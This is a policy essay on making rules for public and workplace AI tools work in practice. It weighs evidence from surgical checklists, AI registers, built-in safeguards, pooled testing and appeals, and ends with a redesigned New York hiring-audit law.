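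One explanation is that many teams did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which draws on an editorial by Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, casts doubt on such figures. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, most of whom described incomplete or inconsistent use. Several said that staff marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. One surgeon said nurses were "biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Only a small share of the clinicians invited took part, so the interviews don't show how common this was.

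Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. But staff may skip steps in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway.

Ontario's hospitals may also have lacked support. The province did not require teams to train together. Several studies that found large effects combined the checklist with training or a wider safety programme. In Scotland, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms when hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national programme, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement. A general trend is therefore a less likely cause, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the checklist rather than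 the rest of the programme.

Finally, the first results may have overstated the benefit, because the hospitals knew that researchers were watching and journals are more likely to publish successes. Ontario's study was also a before-and-after comparison and had some of the same weaknesses, but it included almost every hospital in the province, not just the keen ones.

All three explanations are probably partly true. Reported use of 98% or more is hard to believe after the interviews, but nobody has shown that full use would have reproduced the first study's results in Ontario.

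An AI rule that requires a checklist will probably have the same problem if the person responsible for a step is also the only one who records it. A recruiter can tick "I reviewed this application independently" as easily as a nurse can tick "team briefing complete". Detroit's face recognition rules are better in this respect, because several people must approve a lead and prosecutors receive the report. A checklist works only if someone else can check at least some of the steps and staff can record "not done" without getting into trouble.

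### Registers that agencies fill in themselves

A public register lists the AI tools that organisations use. It could help people find out that a tool affected them, and it gives journalists and inspectors somewhere to start. The evidence on registers is about AI specifically, but it mainly shows who filed an entry.

New York City agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year. A tool counts if it uses AI or similar data analysis, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. According to the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported a total of 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 tools the year before. The other 39 agencies, including the department that enforces the hiring law, reported none.

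The increase may mean that agencies bought more tools or disclosed more of the ones they already had. The zeros are just as hard to interpret, because each agency decides which of its tools meet the definition. At a 2024 hearing, Alex Foard of the technology office told a council member that the office asks agencies to certify their reports and "we accept that certification", according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

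The council member had asked about the Department of Buildings, which has reported no tools. The Forum, a local newspaper, reported after a 2023 state audit that the department let façade inspectors use AI to look for defects and did not require them to disclose it. The department may be right that it has nothing to report, since it is the inspectors who use the tools. But a resident relying on the register would not learn that AI had helped judge whether a wall was safe.

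The register also includes tools of little importance. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) found an entry for an image that Google's Gemini generated as the basis for an app's icon. The entry for a health department chatbot gives little detail about what staff ask it. Other entries are much more informative. The city's child welfare agency describes a model that picks about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 yearly investigations for an extra quality check, and explains what data the model learned from and who sees the scores.

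When state auditors returned in 2026, they found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report them, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that the technology office had only "partially implemented" each of the three recommendations from the 2023 audit.

Britain's experience suggests that a mandate produces more records if someone at the centre of government follows up with departments. The government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. By May 2025 it had published 59 records, 53 of them in the previous 12 months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It then promised to publish a record for every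 relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that it did so by the end of 2025, and puts the total at 125 records. The promise did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments, or any tool that a department had failed to identify.

A mandate doesn't guarantee useful entries, though. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI, but many of the statements are hard to find or contain little information, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the Australian research centre ADM+S.

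It is also unclear whether registers change how anyone uses a tool. *Working in the open*, from Britain's Government Digital Service, describes a March 2026 evaluation of how far the records increased public understanding and trust. But people could trust a tool more after reading about it even if staff used it badly.

A register would be more reliable if it were checked against purchase records, since a city has usually paid for the software it uses. This check would miss free chatbots and tools that staff built themselves. A stricter rule would make registration a condition of use, as the EU AI Act will for high-risk systems in public bodies. An agency that forgot to register a tool would then break the rule by running it, and an inspector would only need to see the tool in use to establish the breach.

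### Safeguards that are already switched on

Most AI rules require a busy deployer to add something, such as a test, a notice or a review, but the tool usually keeps running if the deployer does nothing. A model supplier or vendor can instead build the safeguard in, so that the deployer has to act to remove it.

New York's child welfare model ranks investigations by the risk of severe harm to a child, but neither the investigators nor the staff who do the extra check see the scores. A high score therefore can't influence their view of a family, and they don't have to remember to ignore it. The only evidence that this works as intended is the agency's own description.

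Rodriguez and colleagues' test of custom chatbots is the best evidence that a supplier's choices carry through to the final product. The chatbots mostly got the same verdicts as ordinary ChatGPT. If the supplier had fixed a problem in the underlying model, most of them would probably have improved without their creators doing anything, though the researchers didn't test this. The same result shows that a supplier's mistakes spread just as easily.

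The usual objection is that suppliers do not know where their product will be used. They may not know whether an app is for adults or small children, and if a vendor chooses one alert threshold for a sepsis model, it will be wrong for some hospitals.

This objection is strong where the right setting depends on local facts, but weaker where nearly every deployer needs the same protection or where the supplier could ask the deployer. A supplier could apply its rules for children to every new toy or companion app, and let the developer switch them off by declaring that the product is for adults. Some developers would lie, but currently they can leave a safeguard out without having to lie. A sepsis model's vendor could require each hospital to choose a threshold after seeing results from its own patients.

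Defaults fail if they are so annoying that everyone removes them. If a chatbot refused ordinary medical questions, most health apps would switch off that safeguard. Suppliers should therefore track how often customers remove each default. Suppliers also have little control over downloaded models, or over developers who switch to a supplier with weaker defaults.

### Testing that small deployers can share

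Some small deployers fail to test their tools because they have too few staff or too few cases. They can solve both problems by pooling their records and paying one team to analyze them.

Combining records can make these estimates much more precise. The small hospital in the earlier example, whose model catches a third of its 70 sepsis cases, could only tell that the true rate was between 22% and 44%. If 20 such hospitals combined their records, they would have 1,400 cases, and the range would narrow to between 31% and 36%. For a minority group with ten cases at each hospital, of which the model catches 30%, the range would be between about 7% and 65% at one hospital, and between about 24% and 36% with the combined records.

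But an average can hide poor results at some hospitals. Suppose the model catches 38% of cases at 15 of the hospitals and 20% at the other five. The pooled figure is still about a third, and the five hospitals would wrongly assume that it applied to them. The joint team should also compare groups of similar hospitals, such as rural and urban ones.

The evidence for pooling testing resources is encouraging but weak. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems, which can share analysts, test their models more than independent hospitals do. But they also have more money, and they may report a single test as if every member hospital had done it. A trial that offered shared testing to some independent hospitals and not others would separate these explanations.

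A voluntary scheme could easily look effective when it isn't. Levine gives an example from a federal programme for workplaces with good safety records. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later, some firms will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms can join. The members will look much safer than their industry, although the programme prevented no injuries. A certificate for "responsible" AI deployers would look effective for the same reason if only those with good test results could get it.

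The audits also need a source of funding. In Gujarat, the central fund came from money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether plants would accept a permanent charge. A fee paid by all deployers could not depend on what the auditor found, or the old conflict of interest would return. It should also rise with the deployer's size, because a fee that is minor for a hospital chain could equal the cost of a nurse's shifts at a rural hospital.

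### Appeals that people can find

An appeal can correct a mistake that no audit would catch, because the affected person often has information the tool lacked, as the tenant in Colorado's example did. Managers and regulators can also learn from appeals where a tool goes wrong.

Most of the evidence on appeals and complaints shows how they fail, as state auditors found when they tested New York's helpline. The 2026 follow-up audit found that the city had no formal process for public concerns about its own AI systems. Laws the council passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to create one. City & State reported that the office was due by June 2026 and that the city had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

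Even a well-run appeal system will miss most errors. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If half of them notice that the employer used a tool, a fifth of those suspect a mistake, and half of those complete an appeal, the employer receives 50 appeals. Even if it decides all 50 correctly, 950 errors remain. Employers can help more people notice the tool and complete an appeal by putting the notice and the appeal link in the rejection message. Helping applicants recognize a mistake is harder, because one applicant can't see a pattern across thousands.

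People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so if reviewers overturn 40 of the 50 decisions, that doesn't mean 80% of all rejections were wrong. A low number of appeals doesn't prove that decisions are accurate either. An agency could learn more by having the same reviewers examine a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

No experiment has measured how much an appeal route improves AI decisions. The hotline workers in Allegheny County often noticed faulty risk scores, which gives some reason for hope, because an appeal supplies the kind of outside information that helped them. But the reviewer must have time to read the appeal and authority to change the result. The review must also be quick, because an applicant gains little if the employer reverses a rejection after filling the job.

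### What tighter rules do to useful discretion

All these measures make it harder to depart quietly from a rule, and some quiet departures do good. Random inspections would soon have stopped the Veterans Administration doctors who treated outpatients by pretending they planned to admit them. A recruiter who ignores a ranking to give an unusual candidate a chance might stop doing so if every departure needed a written reason.

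The objection doesn't apply equally to every measure. Independent auditors and public registers mostly limit the discretion of managers, who decide whether a rule covers the organisation and how hard to look for problems. They don't tell a recruiter whom to interview. The case for protecting managers' discretion is much weaker, because managers usually benefit from it themselves. Appeals can even add discretion, since they let a person set aside a result that doesn't fit the case.

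Checklists and built-in safeguards do constrain frontline workers, but the Canadian interviews show that hospitals also alter the checklists. Small hospitals sensibly removed items about operations they never performed. But many hospitals changed who had to be present or where staff completed each part, so the team might never have the conversation the checklist was meant to prompt. Staff generally regarded changes as necessary, and some doctors wanted the checklist to be easier to modify.

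A reasonable compromise is to require the few steps that the benefit depends on and let people adapt the rest, but it is hard to know which steps those are. Gagliardi and colleagues called for research on which parts of the surgical checklist hospitals can change safely, and most AI rules have far less evidence behind them than the checklist. Until there is more evidence, the people who write a rule can allow departures but ask for a short reason, so that they learn where the rule doesn't fit.

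Recording reasons also has drawbacks. Some of the clinicians complained that the extra paperwork took time away from patients. The requirement may also discourage workers from making kind exceptions that they would not want to defend in writing. A rule-maker can reduce this loss by using the records to revise the rule rather than to punish individuals, though staff will believe that only after they have seen it happen. Even then, workers will stop making some good exceptions, and where the rule itself is bad, the people it affects will be worse off until somebody changes it.

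### A redesigned hiring-audit law

New York's hiring law could incorporate most of these ideas. The version below keeps the bias audit but changes who decides whether an employer needs one, who carries it out and what happens afterwards.

| Problem | Redesigned duty | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Employers privately decide that they are not covered | Every employer declares each year whether software scores, ranks or screens its applicants; the law presumes that such software influenced the decision | Not tested |
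| Employers choose their auditors | The city assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common fund and has a second auditor recheck one audit in five | Well tested as a package, for pollution |
| Employers can withhold bad results | The auditor sends the report to the city, which puts it in a public register | Not tested separately |
| The city waits for complaints | Inspectors visit 200 randomly chosen employers a year, including some that declared no tool | Fairly well tested, for workplace safety |
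| Recruiters see only top-ranked applicants | The software adds some lower-ranked résumés by default and records which ones the recruiter opens | Not tested |
| Applicants can't identify the tool | Each rejection message names the tool and links to an appeal form | Not tested |

The yearly declaration matters most, because the other duties depend on knowing who uses a tool. To make it risky for employers to lie, the law could let them use only tools whose vendors give the city a list of their New York customers. Officials could then check the declarations against the vendors' lists in an afternoon. Tools that employers built themselves would not appear on these lists, which is one reason to inspect some employers that declared nothing.

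The inspections need not be expensive. If each took three working days, 200 inspections would take 600 days, or about a year's work for three full-time inspectors. The inspectors would need enough technical skill to question an audit.

For the employer with 400 applicants, the software would mainly change the recruiter's list. It would pick ten résumés at random from the 360 that the recruiter would otherwise never open and mix them with the top 40, without showing the ranks. At a minute each, the extra résumés would add ten minutes, compared with more than five hours to read everything. If the recruiter wanted to interview one of the ten, the tool might be missing other good candidates, although one vacancy would prove little. After 20 vacancies, the employer would have opinions on 200 low-ranked applicants and could see whether the tool was missing many good ones. The employer could switch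 the feature off, but would have to record why.

The law would also need a consequence for bad results, since the plants in Gujarat had reason to fear their regulator. If an employer's tool favoured one group by more than chance could explain, the employer would have six months to show that the difference reflected a real requirement of the job, change the tool or stop using it. The test for chance matters because a full audit contains 23 ratios, and a few may be low by chance. Small employers would pay a lower fee to pool their records in a shared audit, and the auditor would report separately on groups of similar employers.

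Assigned auditors still couldn't calculate a ratio for applicants who don't state their race or sex. The city could require employers to ask for this information on a separate form that recruiters never see, but applicants could decline to answer. Employers would also fight the law harder than they fought the present one, and they would again be most likely to win an exemption through the definition of a covered tool.

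Half of the measures have never been tested, so the city should phase in the law in a way that tests them. It could randomly choose half of the covered employers to start a year before the rest. The city should then compare how many low-ranked résumés recruiters in each group open on their own initiative and whom they invite to interview. Both groups would have to keep those records from the first day. Counting published audits would not be enough, because the law would require more of them from the early group.
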